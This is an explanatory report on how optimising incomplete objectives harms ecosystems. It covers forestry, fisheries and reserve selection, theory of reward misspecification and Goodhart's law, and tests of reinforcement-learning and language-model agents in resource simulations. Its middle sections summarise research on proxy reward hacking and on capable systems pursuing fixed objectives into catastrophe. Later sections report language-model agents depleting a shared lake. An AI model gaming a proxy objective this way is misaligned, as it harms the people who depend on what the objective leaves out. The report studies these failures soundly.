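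Even when total demand is fixed, the best way to arrange farmland depends on the species. Suppose a district of 1,000 hectares needs 2,000 tonnes of grain. Farmers could farm all the land at low intensity, producing 2 tonnes per hectare, or farm half intensively, producing 4 tonnes per hectare, and leave the rest wild. If a bird species has one breeding pair per hectare of wild land and none in intensive fields, the second plan supports 500 pairs. Low-intensity farming supports more pairs only if its fields hold more than half as many per hectare as wild land.

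The services a crop needs depend on how close the habitat is. Wild bees in a distant reserve won't pollinate an orchard, so a plan that suits rare birds might still leave a fruit grower short of pollinators.

### When one goal protects the rest

A manager with a single goal may also protect everything that goal requires. Cox cites the US Endangered Species Act, under which agencies generally manage for one *indicator species* in the hope of supporting its whole habitat. For instance, officials protecting an owl that needs old trees have a reason to keep those trees. Cox notes that ecologists have long disagreed about whether this works better than managing the ecosystem as a whole.

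The same reasoning can apply to a crop. Maney and colleagues mention Nestlé's project to protect pollinators for its coffee suppliers as a sign that some companies already act on this dependence. The motive is plausible, though the project's existence doesn't show that bee numbers have increased.

This argument, like the dependence condition, relies on the fact that the output needs the process. Whether managers protect or damage that process depends on whether they know about it and how soon the damage shows. South Australia's foresters burned organic matter that their pines needed, then changed their methods after second crops grew poorly.

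Managing for a single goal also protects only the species that goal depends on. A coffee grower has reason to keep the common bees that do most of the pollinating but not the rare ones. Managers can also sometimes support the chosen species artificially, as German foresters did when they put up nest boxes for birds. The number of birds is then a less reliable measure of the forest's condition.

### What separates collapse from tolerable loss

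The cost of replacing a lost process often decides how serious the loss is. If wild bees add $900 per hectare to a fruit harvest and the grower can hire hives that do the same work for $200, losing the wild bees costs $200 per hectare. If the hired bees do only half the work, the loss rises to $650, which is $200 for the hives plus $450 in lost harvest. Maney and colleagues point out that small farmers, especially in the tropics, often have less money for such substitutes, so a loss that is minor for one farm can ruin another. Substitutes may also stop working once the original stock falls too low, since many of them extend a natural process instead of replacing it, like a water treatment plant that still needs a river to draw from.

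Damage is easier to ignore when the ecosystem responds slowly. At the 3% yearly discount used in the earlier forestry model, an owner values a dollar lost in 40 years at 31 cents today, and may have sold the land by then. Slow change leaves time to correct a mistake, but only if someone measures the stock itself, because output will stay high for years. A fast response doesn't guarantee a timely correction either. China's government ended its sparrow campaign within about two years, but harvests had already suffered.

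Whether a threshold exists matters most when managers want to undo the damage. If there isn't one, they can usually reduce the pressure and wait for the ecosystem to recover. A threshold also means that the same extra pressure can be harmless or disastrous depending on the starting point. In the Lake Mendota model, adding 0.5 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year leaves the water clear if the load starts at 0.9 grams, but turns it murky if the load starts at 1.4. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues list thresholds in many real systems, including lakes and dry grazing land, and note that people often don't notice the decline until they have crossed one.

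Decision-makers who bear the loss themselves have a reason to prevent it. Suppose clearing a hillside earns its owner $100,000, reduces the owner's later harvests by $20,000 and causes $150,000 of flood damage in a town below. The owner gains $80,000, but the owner and the town together lose $70,000. Information about the flood won't change the owner's financial incentive unless the town can pay the owner not to clear the hillside, sue or regulate.

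Many people who benefit from an ecosystem neither live in it nor control what happens to it. *Mapping the planet's critical natural assets* identifies the ecosystems that supply most of nature's local benefits. At least 87% of the world's people live in areas that benefit from these ecosystems, but only 16% live on the land that contains them. Even those 16% may have little say, because a company or ministry elsewhere often makes the decision to clear a forest.

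## What does theory say about optimising an incomplete objective?

Suppose a district has 100 hectares of forest. It uses x of them for timber and leaves the rest as protective forest, which holds the soil and steadies the streams. People there need both, so the true value of the arrangement is:

true value = √(x × (100 − x))

The district's forester counts only x:

| Hectares under timber (the proxy) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
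|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 40 | 50 | 40 | 22 | 0 |

A forester who maximises timber area does everyone some good at first, because going from 20 to 50 hectares raises the true value from 40 to 50. Beyond 50 hectares the true value falls, returning to 40 at 80 hectares and reaching zero at 100, where the proxy is highest. The last five hectares alone reduce the true value by 22, more than twice the gain from the first thirty hectares added.

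The fall in value depends on the formula. If a timber hectare were always worth 2 and a protective hectare always worth 1, the best plan would be all timber, and maximising the forester's count would produce it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out some of the conditions that determine whether maximising an incomplete objective causes such a fall.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

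*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but all of them draw on the same limited resource, such as land or money.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, so the district would lose all its protective forest. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and score higher.

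This outcome is not always bad, but the second theorem gives two conditions that together make it so. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each extra unit of the favoured attribute adds less value while using up resources that would do more good elsewhere. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. When both conditions hold, the true value to the person eventually drops below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

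A forest can't get that bad, because the area of protective land can't fall below zero. The second condition still matters in the district. If the law kept 30 hectares protected, the forester would stop at 70 hectares of timber, and the true value would be 46, higher than the starting value of 40.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, optimising them eventually reduces the total value below its starting level.

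The same model also shows when an incomplete objective helps. At 20 hectares of timber, one more adds about 1 to the true value, while losing a protective hectare costs about 0.25. At 50 hectares the two effects are equal. An objective made up of whatever is most valuable *at the moment* therefore improves things for a while, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. (If it might waste them, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.)

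People then have to revise the objective before it stops being useful. If timber starts at 20 hectares and expands by 5 hectares a year, a manager who reviews the plan after six years finds the best possible mix, with 50 hectares of timber, while one who waits twelve years finds 80 hectares of timber and no gain.

### Paying people for what can be measured

Incomplete objectives cause similar trouble when people are paid to pursue them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores had worried that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and writing in favour of tested skills.

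Suppose an hour of felling is worth $10 to a landowner and an hour of soil care is worth $8. The landowner can measure felling exactly but can't measure soil care at all. If each extra hour of felling makes the worker give up *k* hours of soil care, the best bonus per hour of felling is:

bonus = 10 − 8k

If k is 0.5, the landowner should pay $6 rather than $10. If k is above 1.25, the bonus should be negative. But k can also be negative, when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a forester measuring trees in a stand can look for bark beetles with little extra effort. At k = −0.5 the best bonus rises to $14, because paying for the measured task also gets more of the unmeasured one done.

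In Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known case, which is more extreme, the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't care how it is divided between tasks. The job is worthless if the unmeasured task goes undone. Even a tiny bonus then moves all the worker's effort to the measured task, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. For example, if a forester has 100 days and the value of the work is √(felling days × soil-care days), a fixed wage with instructions to split the time evenly produces a value of 50. With a bonus of one cent per felling day, the forester spends all 100 days felling and the value falls to zero.

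Real workers usually care about more than that cent, so the result exaggerates how sharply they shift their effort. The direction of the shift is more believable, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for it. American fast-food chains typically paid the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while people who ran nearly identical restaurants as franchises kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties. Franchise holders also bear the loss if the restaurant deteriorates, which makes strong rewards for current sales less dangerous. By the same reasoning, a payment per cubic metre is riskier when it goes to a contractor felling someone else's trees than when it goes to an owner who expects to keep the land.

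### Why the true score often rises before it falls

In reinforcement learning, the "bonus" is the reward that a program learns to maximise. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the true reward rises and then falls. They represent each way the program could behave as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. These points fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction through the shape, and training moves the program as far in that direction as the sides allow.

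If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, training improves both at first. Once the program reaches a boundary of the feasible region, it has to move along that boundary, which can lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

A second district shows how this works. It has 20 hectares of timber, 40 of protective forest and 40 of bare land, and its planner maximises timber area by planting the bare land first. Value here is a simple weighted sum, in which each timber hectare counts as 1:

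| Worth of a protective hectare | At the start | Bare land planted | Everything under timber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 100 |

Planting the bare land is good in both cases. When the bare land runs out, the planner starts converting protective forest, and whether that does harm depends on how much the forest is worth. A fall in true value is more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true value is larger. That angle is about 63° in the first row and 27° in the second.

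Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Someone has to put an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the truth. Training should stop as soon as:

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

In the district, the size of the proxy reward is 1. Planting bare land gains 1 per unit of distance, while converting protective forest gains 0.71 because it changes the plan in two ways at once. If θ is 63°, its sine is 0.89, which is more than 0.71, so the planner should stop when the bare land runs out. If θ is 27°, its sine is 0.45, which is less than 0.71, so the planner can safely continue.

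The researchers tested the idea in small artificial worlds, such as grids in which a program looks for a rewarding square. They generated random pairs of rewards and a range of proxies between them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. This is good evidence that the effect can occur without a contrived proxy, but the figure can't be used to estimate how often forest plans go wrong, because people don't choose a forest's objectives at random.

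The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule protects against the worst true reward within the angle, even though continuing would usually improve most of the others. If the second planner sets θ at 63° when a protective hectare is worth 0.5, the district stops at 80 when it could have reached 100. If θ is too small, the program may do as badly as with no rule.

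### Statistical, extreme and causal failures

These models cover only some of the ways a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures by cause.

**Regressional** failure occurs because the highest measurements tend to be overestimates. Suppose stands of trees average 300 cubic metres per hectare, and both the real differences between stands and the survey errors have a standard deviation of 30. The best estimate for a stand that measures 400 is only 350. This happens with every imperfect measure, but choosing that stand is still sensible, and a statistician can correct for the overestimate.

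**Extremal** failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where people observed the proxy working. The rule relating the proxy to the goal may only ever have been approximate, or a different rule may apply beyond some point, as when a lake turns murky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as people push it further.

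**Causal** failure comes from acting on the system. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind measurements to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A plantation that exhausts its soil is similar, because growing the timber changes the conditions that made the ground productive. Putting up nest boxes to increase a bird count is another version, because it raises the count directly.

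Manheim and Garrabrant add an **adversarial** form, in which other people exploit the measure. For example, some Chilean landowners cleared native forest to claim planting subsidies.

One case can involve several of these failures. In Germany, planting spruce outside its natural range was an extremal problem, and the uniform stands that helped beetles to spread were a causal one. The classification is useful mainly because each type of failure requires different evidence. For example, better surveys reduce regressional error but won't show what happens beyond a threshold that nobody has crossed.

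### When pursuing a proxy is harmless

Some imperfect proxies remain good guides even under heavy optimisation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a proxy as the goal plus an error. In this model, optimising means keeping only the options that score above a cut-off on the proxy, then raising the cut-off.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. When the error is unrelated to the goal, its long-run share of the proxy's value is:

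goal ÷ proxy ≈ variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

If the goal has a variance of 4 and the proxy's error has a variance of 1, selecting options above a very high proxy cut-off yields a goal value of about 80% of that cut-off. Yet the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among these top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A manager who checked the correlation only among the best plans could wrongly conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

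Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are fairly common, can be much worse, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a good plan. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi built so that large errors accompany poor outcomes, doubling a high cut-off can reduce the expected value of the goal to a quarter of what it was. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found similar harm when the error has a heavier tail than the goal.

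The theory concerns errors across the plans that someone might choose. Losses in ecosystems often have heavy tails, as wildfire sizes do, but this doesn't establish that the errors across plans have them too. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice.

Restricting the choice of plans can also make a proxy safe. Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks any two options in the opposite order from the true objective. Counting timber hectares is hackable in the first district because it ranks 80 hectares above 50. If the only permitted plans were 20, 30, 40 and 50 hectares, it would rank them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general results. With a rich enough range of options, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true objective. With a finite list of options, a safe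 and useful proxy exists under mild conditions, but planners would still have to find it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy can be hackable without being harmful. A planner might never choose the plans that the proxy and the true objective rank differently, or it might choose one and still improve on what it had before.

Some scoring errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn by gradually making high-scoring outputs more likely. Such a program can get stuck on a mediocre output because it produces that output often and rarely tries the best one. Scoring the mediocre output too low can help the program move on to better ones. For example, a planning program that mostly proposes decent spruce plantations might find a better mix of species sooner if its designers underrated spruce.

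The proof covers a simplified learner facing a single task. It also concerns the search for a good answer, so it does not apply to a planner that already calculates the exact optimum.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, as a timber total does. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any such objective produces a catastrophe. A designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to prevent this, but limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

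Germany's foresters had limited capability in this sense, because fires, storms and grazing animals kept breaking up their uniform stands. Some of that interference may have protected the forest. But Marklund and colleagues also assume that simple or random behaviour is safe. That is doubtful for ecosystems, since crowds in China nearly wiped out the country's sparrows with only pots and pans.

### Adding slow stocks

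Land, water and nutrients are limited and shared, so the basic trade-off in these models is realistic. But most of them lack a stock that changes slowly and affects later output.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is weaker when the proxy depends on an omitted attribute, because the proof assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always leaves room to raise the proxy. That assumption doesn't hold for soil if the timber needs it. In the earlier soil-stock model, a patient, well-informed planner seeking the highest steady yield keeps half the original fertility rather than exhausting the soil, even though soil isn't in the objective. Half may still be too little for a town that relies on the soil to filter its water.

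This protection disappears if the planner is impatient. In that model, a program with a fifty-year horizon would take everything. The protection also disappears if the program's equations leave out the soil's effect on growth.

Slow stocks do more damage to the reassuring result about regular reviews. Return to the first district, where timber expands by 5 hectares a year, and suppose the manager stops as soon as the measured value falls. If clearing has its full effect at once, the manager stops in year 7 with a value of almost 50. Now suppose that cleared slopes keep holding soil and water for twelve years:

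| Year | Hectares under timber | Value the manager measures | Value once all effects have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 55 | 66 | 50 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 13 | 85 | 79.8 | 36 |

The first measured fall, in year 13, is tiny. By then the district is heading for a value below its starting value, even though the manager reviewed the plan every year. More frequent reviews wouldn't help much, but measuring the condition of the slopes would.

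Soil damage may not show until long after a worker has left, which strengthens Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weaker bonuses. The delay also makes their remedy of letting the worker own the asset less effective, because an owner may sell the land before the damage shows. They say their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which is far shorter than most rotations.

Karwowski and colleagues' geometric argument still applies to the soil model, because the program's description of each situation can include the state of the soil. Their stopping rule is harder to apply, since someone has to know how today's felling changes the soil decades later. In their experiments, true reward fell less when programs gave less weight to future rewards. That finding may not carry over to the soil model, where giving too little weight to the future is the flaw in the objective.

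### Adding thresholds

A threshold makes overshooting more harmful. In the delayed example, the manager who stops at 85 hectares could replant some protective forest and eventually recover the lost value. If the slopes can't recover once fewer than 30 hectares of protective forest remain, it is already too late to do this when the first warning arrives.

Thresholds most weaken the more reassuring results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement only for small changes, and near a threshold "small" can mean a hectare or two. They also assume that value changes smoothly, so the guarantee does not cover a sudden drop. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case requires the proxy's errors to stay modest even for extreme plans, but a proxy that was slightly wrong in a clear lake can be badly wrong in a murky one, and tests on ordinary plans would not reveal this.

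Early stopping can still work, because the program stops while searching for a plan, before anyone fells a tree. If the simulation includes a threshold, crossing it during the search does no harm to the real forest. If the simulation omits a threshold, the program's model of the forest is wrong, and limiting the angle between two rewards doesn't protect against that error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of hackability to such errors and finds a similar impossibility result. Unlike with rewards, however, there is no guarantee that a safe model exists for a finite list of plans.

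## What do automated planners optimise, and where have they failed?

An automated planner searches for the plan that scores best on an objective function. Reserve-selection programs look for the cheapest set of sites that meets a list of conservation targets. Reinforcement-learning programs learn by trial and error in a simulated fishery or seascape which actions earn a high reward. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, receive their goal in words. Agencies use reserve-selection programs in real planning, but the evidence below on reinforcement-learning programs and language models comes from simulations.

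### Choosing reserves at the lowest cost

Marxan and prioritizr are two widely used reserve-selection programs. Their users divide a region into sites, list the species and habitats they care about (the features), and set a target for each, such as a fifth of its remaining area. The basic problem is then:

minimise the sum of (cost of site × x)

subject to, for every feature: the sum of (amount in site × x) ≥ target

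Here x is 1 for a site in the plan and 0 for a site left out. prioritizr hands this problem to a solver that can find the cheapest plan exactly, or get within a stated margin of it. Marxan turns missed targets into penalties and looks for the lowest total:

score = cost of sites + weight × length of reserve boundaries + penalties for missed targets

It searches by adding and removing sites at random, sometimes accepting a worse plan so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. The boundary term favours compact reserves.

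These formulas are safer than a forester's timber total in one respect. Every listed feature has a minimum, so the program can't sacrifice one of them completely to improve another. But the program gives no credit for exceeding a minimum. In this invented example, the plan must protect 100 hectares of wetland and 100 of forest:

| Site | Cost | Wetland (ha) | Forest (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 60 | 0 |
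| B | $12,000 | 50 | 50 |
| C | $9,000 | 0 | 60 |
| D | $25,000 | 100 | 100 |

The cheapest plan is to buy D alone. Buying A, B and C would cost $6,000 more, but it would protect an extra 10 hectares of each habitat and spread them over three places, so one fire couldn't destroy everything. Neither advantage affects the program's selection unless someone sets higher targets or requires several sites.

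Automated planners that minimise cost also favour land that nobody wants to farm or log, as governments did when they pursued area targets. Setting a separate target for each habitat partly corrects this, because a plan that must include lowland forest can't consist entirely of mountaintops, but it works only for habitats that have a target.

### CAPTAIN and the order of decisions

Reserve-selection programs usually calculate one plan from a snapshot of the data. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, object that agencies protect land gradually, while the climate and the distribution of species keep changing. They work on CAPTAIN, a reinforcement-learning planner that Daniele Silvestro and others introduced in 2022. It chooses sites in stages, and its original reward was:

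reward = reduction in species' extinction risk − accumulated cost

At each step, the new version rewards choosing a site that is better than the average of those still available, so random choices earn about zero. It also replaces the cost penalty with a fixed limit on the number of sites.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested several versions on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. Each version could protect 17,000 map cells. These are the simulator's projections of how many species would end up in each risk category:

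| Plan | Least concern | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Older method, 1,000 cells at a time | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Older method, 50 cells at a time | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| New method, 50 cells at a time | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| New method, learning the spread of outcomes | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
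| Same, trained on the worst quarter of runs | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The new method left no species endangered, but most of its improvement over the older method came from choosing cells in smaller steps. The older method did equally well once it could also choose 50 cells at a time. The new method's main advantage was speed, with training taking about 19 hours instead of 58.

The version in the last row was meant to make the plan safer in bad years. Quintero Ossa and colleagues write that it improved nothing, although their counts show fewer near-threatened and vulnerable species and two more endangered ones. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

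A more serious limitation is that the results can't show whether any of these plans would still work in a real marine heatwave. The researchers ran each finished plan through ten random patterns of disturbance, meant to represent events such as heatwaves, and no species changed category. But the simulated disturbances were mild, and every run used the same climate scenario.

The version that learned the spread of outcomes chose a map that differed by 48% from those of the simpler new method and the older method with small steps, yet the species counts were close. If very different sets of sites score almost equally, an agency can probably choose between them on other grounds, such as the needs of local fishers, while losing little of the measured goal. The agency can't see those alternatives if the program outputs only its top-scoring map.

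CAPTAIN's developers also compared it with Marxan, and Quintero Ossa and colleagues report that CAPTAIN did substantially better. Silvestro, one of those colleagues, helped develop CAPTAIN, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Learning to set a fishing quota

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, gave an early demonstration of the same approach for harvests. Each year their program, or *agent*, observed the size of a simulated fish stock and set a quota. It learned to maximise:

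catch in year 0 + γ × catch in year 1 + γ² × catch in year 2 + …

When the discount factor γ is below 1, later catches count for less. Mathematicians already knew the best policy for this simple fishery, which is to catch nothing when the stock is below a certain size and only the excess when it is above. The agent had no access to the population equation, but over 100 simulated runs its total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible.

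However, its policy left slightly more fish in the water than necessary, and its quotas were furthest from the ideal at large stock sizes. The simulation rarely reached those sizes, so the errors had little effect on the score. They could matter more in a real fishery where stocks were large more often.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the agent past estimates of Argentina's hake stock. For most of 1986–2014 it recommended much smaller catches than the fleet took, and eventually it would have closed the fishery. As the researchers acknowledge, this shows only that the agent would have been more cautious, because nobody can rerun those years.

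Their other example involves an ecosystem close to a threshold. It collapses when environmental pressure passes about 0.215 on an arbitrary scale, and recovers only if pressure falls to 0.165. The yearly reward is:

b × condition of the ecosystem − c × (conservation effort)²

Here b and c are fixed numbers. Because effort is squared, doing the same repair in one year instead of two costs twice as much. A simple rule would be to make just enough effort each year to stop conditions getting worse. The agent made more effort than that early on and moved the ecosystem further from the threshold. By about the 200th time step, it had earned more in total than the simple rule.

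In three of 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent stopped spending on it. This was consistent with the reward formula, although people who depended on the ecosystem might want to keep trying to save it. The agent generally protected the ecosystem because its designers had included the ecosystem's condition in the reward and the threshold in the simulator, neither of which a timber or catch total provides.

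### Does a learned policy beat the standard rules?

Real fish stocks contain fish of many ages, and one large generation can support a fishery for years. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) simulated such a stock, based on walleye in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. In 2.5% of years, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish appeared. The agents received an estimate of the stock's total weight, with a typical error of 10%, and some also received the average weight of a fish.

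The researchers tried three yearly rewards:

- **Total catch:** the weight of all fish caught.
- **Steady catch:** the yearly catch raised to the power 0.6. Two years of catching 1 unit score 2, while catching 2 units and then none scores only 1.5.
- **Trophy catch:** the weight of fish more than ten years old, with nothing for younger ones.

They compared the agents with a constant harvest rate and with Canada's standard precautionary rule. That rule closes the fishery below 40% of a reference stock and allows full fishing above 80%, the same fractions that mark the zones for northern cod. These are the average scores over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years each (scores are comparable only within a column):

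| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Agent that sees stock weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Agent that also sees average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

An ordinary precautionary rule with better settings, which required no neural network, produced the highest total catch. It caught 11% more than the standard version, and the agents did about as well. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat the policies as essentially equal because single runs vary by about 10%. An average over 500 runs is much more precise, so the 11% gain is probably real within the simulator.

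The clear success for reinforcement learning was the trophy fishery, where the agent given average fish weight scored about 30% more than any other policy. After a large generation of fish appeared, it kept fishing low until they were roughly 8 to 15 years old, then took up to three quarters of the catchable stock in a short burst. The scoring formula doesn't penalise years without fishing, so a lodge that needs guests every summer would prefer a policy that scores lower but allows fishing every year.

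Two results in the table also show that the searches did not always find the best available policy. For steady catch, the agent with more information did worse than the one with less, although it could have ignored the extra measurement. For trophy catch, the optimised precautionary rule scored lower than a constant rate that it could have matched almost exactly. A planner may therefore recommend a policy that falls short even on the objective it was given, and a manager who sees only that policy may not notice.

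### When the simulator is wrong

Neither fishery study compared its agent with standard rules on a population that behaved differently from the simulated one the agent was trained on. The comparisons therefore measure how well the agents learned the simulator, but not how much a fishery would lose if the simulator were wrong.

The logistic fish stock from the fisheries section shows what could go wrong. Suppose the simulator assumes a growth rate r of 0.4 and a capacity K of 1,000 kilotonnes. A fixed quota of 100, a harvest of 20% of the stock, and a rule of catching everything above 500 all yield the maximum of 100 kilotonnes a year. Here is the long-run yearly catch if the real stock grows more slowly or the water supports fewer fish:

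| Rule | Simulator correct | Real r is 0.25 | Real K is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the stock | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everything above 500 | 100 | 62.5 | 33 |
| Best possible | 100 | 62.5 | 60 |

The fixed quota empties the slow-growing stock within ten years. Adding random bad years to the simulator would reveal that weakness, but the 20% rule and the 500 rule would probably still score similarly. Which of those two rules is safer depends on which assumption is wrong, and we can't tell that from their catches in a simulator whose assumptions are correct.

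Lapeyrolerie and colleagues suggest training agents in varied simulated conditions. In this example, training on all three versions of the stock would rule out the fixed quota and reveal the trade-off between the other rules. It would still miss any process missing from all the simulators. The researchers also warn that neural networks are hard to inspect and that a badly chosen reward could cause damage.

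### Telling language models to share a lake

A language-model agent reads instructions and a description of the situation, then writes a reply containing its decision. It has no explicit formula to maximise while it works. The researchers score its performance, but the agent might not be trying to maximise that score.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested such agents with GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes, and a full run lasts 12 months. The instructions explain these rules but deliberately avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

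If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 double to 100 and the group can catch 600 tonnes over the year. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40. The agents then empty it, and their total catch is only 160 tonnes. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch therefore catches more by holding back, provided the others do too.

Across the lake and two equivalent tests (a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute), most of the 15 models failed almost immediately, many within the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. When a deliberately selfish newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

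The models also did worse with the pasture and the river than with the lake, although the arithmetic was the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because the agents had to connect two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Real planning involves many more such connections.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test, mostly with three runs per model. The fishery lasted the full year in every run with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3, but collapsed in the first month with GPT-4o-mini. Survival does not guarantee a good harvest, however. Each GPT-4o agent caught only 71 of a possible 120 tonnes.

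Results improved sharply when an added sentence asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a stated amount. GPT-4o-mini then lasted the full year with a perfect catch. Piatti and colleagues based the sentence on a theory of moral reasoning, but the stated amount was the most that the group could take without shrinking the stock. The improvement may therefore have little to do with morality, because the agents no longer had to do the hardest calculation themselves.

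Changing the wording changed the results even when the arithmetic stayed the same. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear, and most of the models that had emptied the lake now kept the house habitable. Wording a goal therefore takes as much care as choosing a formula, and the effect of the wording is harder to predict.

### Newer models and harder tests

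*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the game. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. Five agents therefore need 35 units, while a full lake can supply 50. Some groups can also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

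| Conditions | Groups without laws | Groups with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The percentages are the share of 40 runs that reached the end without any agent starving. Even with plenty of fish, nearly half the groups without laws failed. These results aren't comparable with the 2024 scores, because an agent can now starve while the lake survives. The apparent benefit of laws is also uncertain, since it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons.

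When there were too few fish, a group could succeed only by using fish it had saved or by removing members. Groups that started with a shared reserve of 100 units succeeded in 27.5% of runs, usually by sharing out the reserve. Without a reserve, agents often proposed removing a member and then voted against the proposal. In a separate test, a removal law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed, but 55% when the removal would happen later.

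More capable models do better on some ecological tasks. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game called Ecosphere, in which players have to work out how species feed, compete and produce waste, then decide what to stock. These are scores over the first five attempts:

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 85.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (in Claude Code) | 80.1 | 35.4 |
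| Claude Opus 5.5 (in OpenCode) | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (in OpenCode) | 69.4 | 44.4 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model take actions. The two Claude models came close to the best human on their best attempts. The average matters more for a real lake, because a manager can't restore the lake and try again. On average, Opus 5.5 was still close, while Opus 5 was far behind. These results come from a single fixed game, so they may not extend to other ecosystems.

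### Balancing two needs

The fishing games mostly test restraint with one resource. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, also tested whether models could balance two needs. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each of four tasks, with 100 steps per run:

- harvest a resource that regrows
- keep one quantity near a target despite random changes
- keep two such quantities near their targets
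- divide effort between two goals, each with diminishing returns

At every step, the models received the current levels and their reward. On the harvesting task, one model harvested too much, which slowed regrowth, and the other harvested too little, but neither exhausted the resource. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target but often failed to keep two near their targets.

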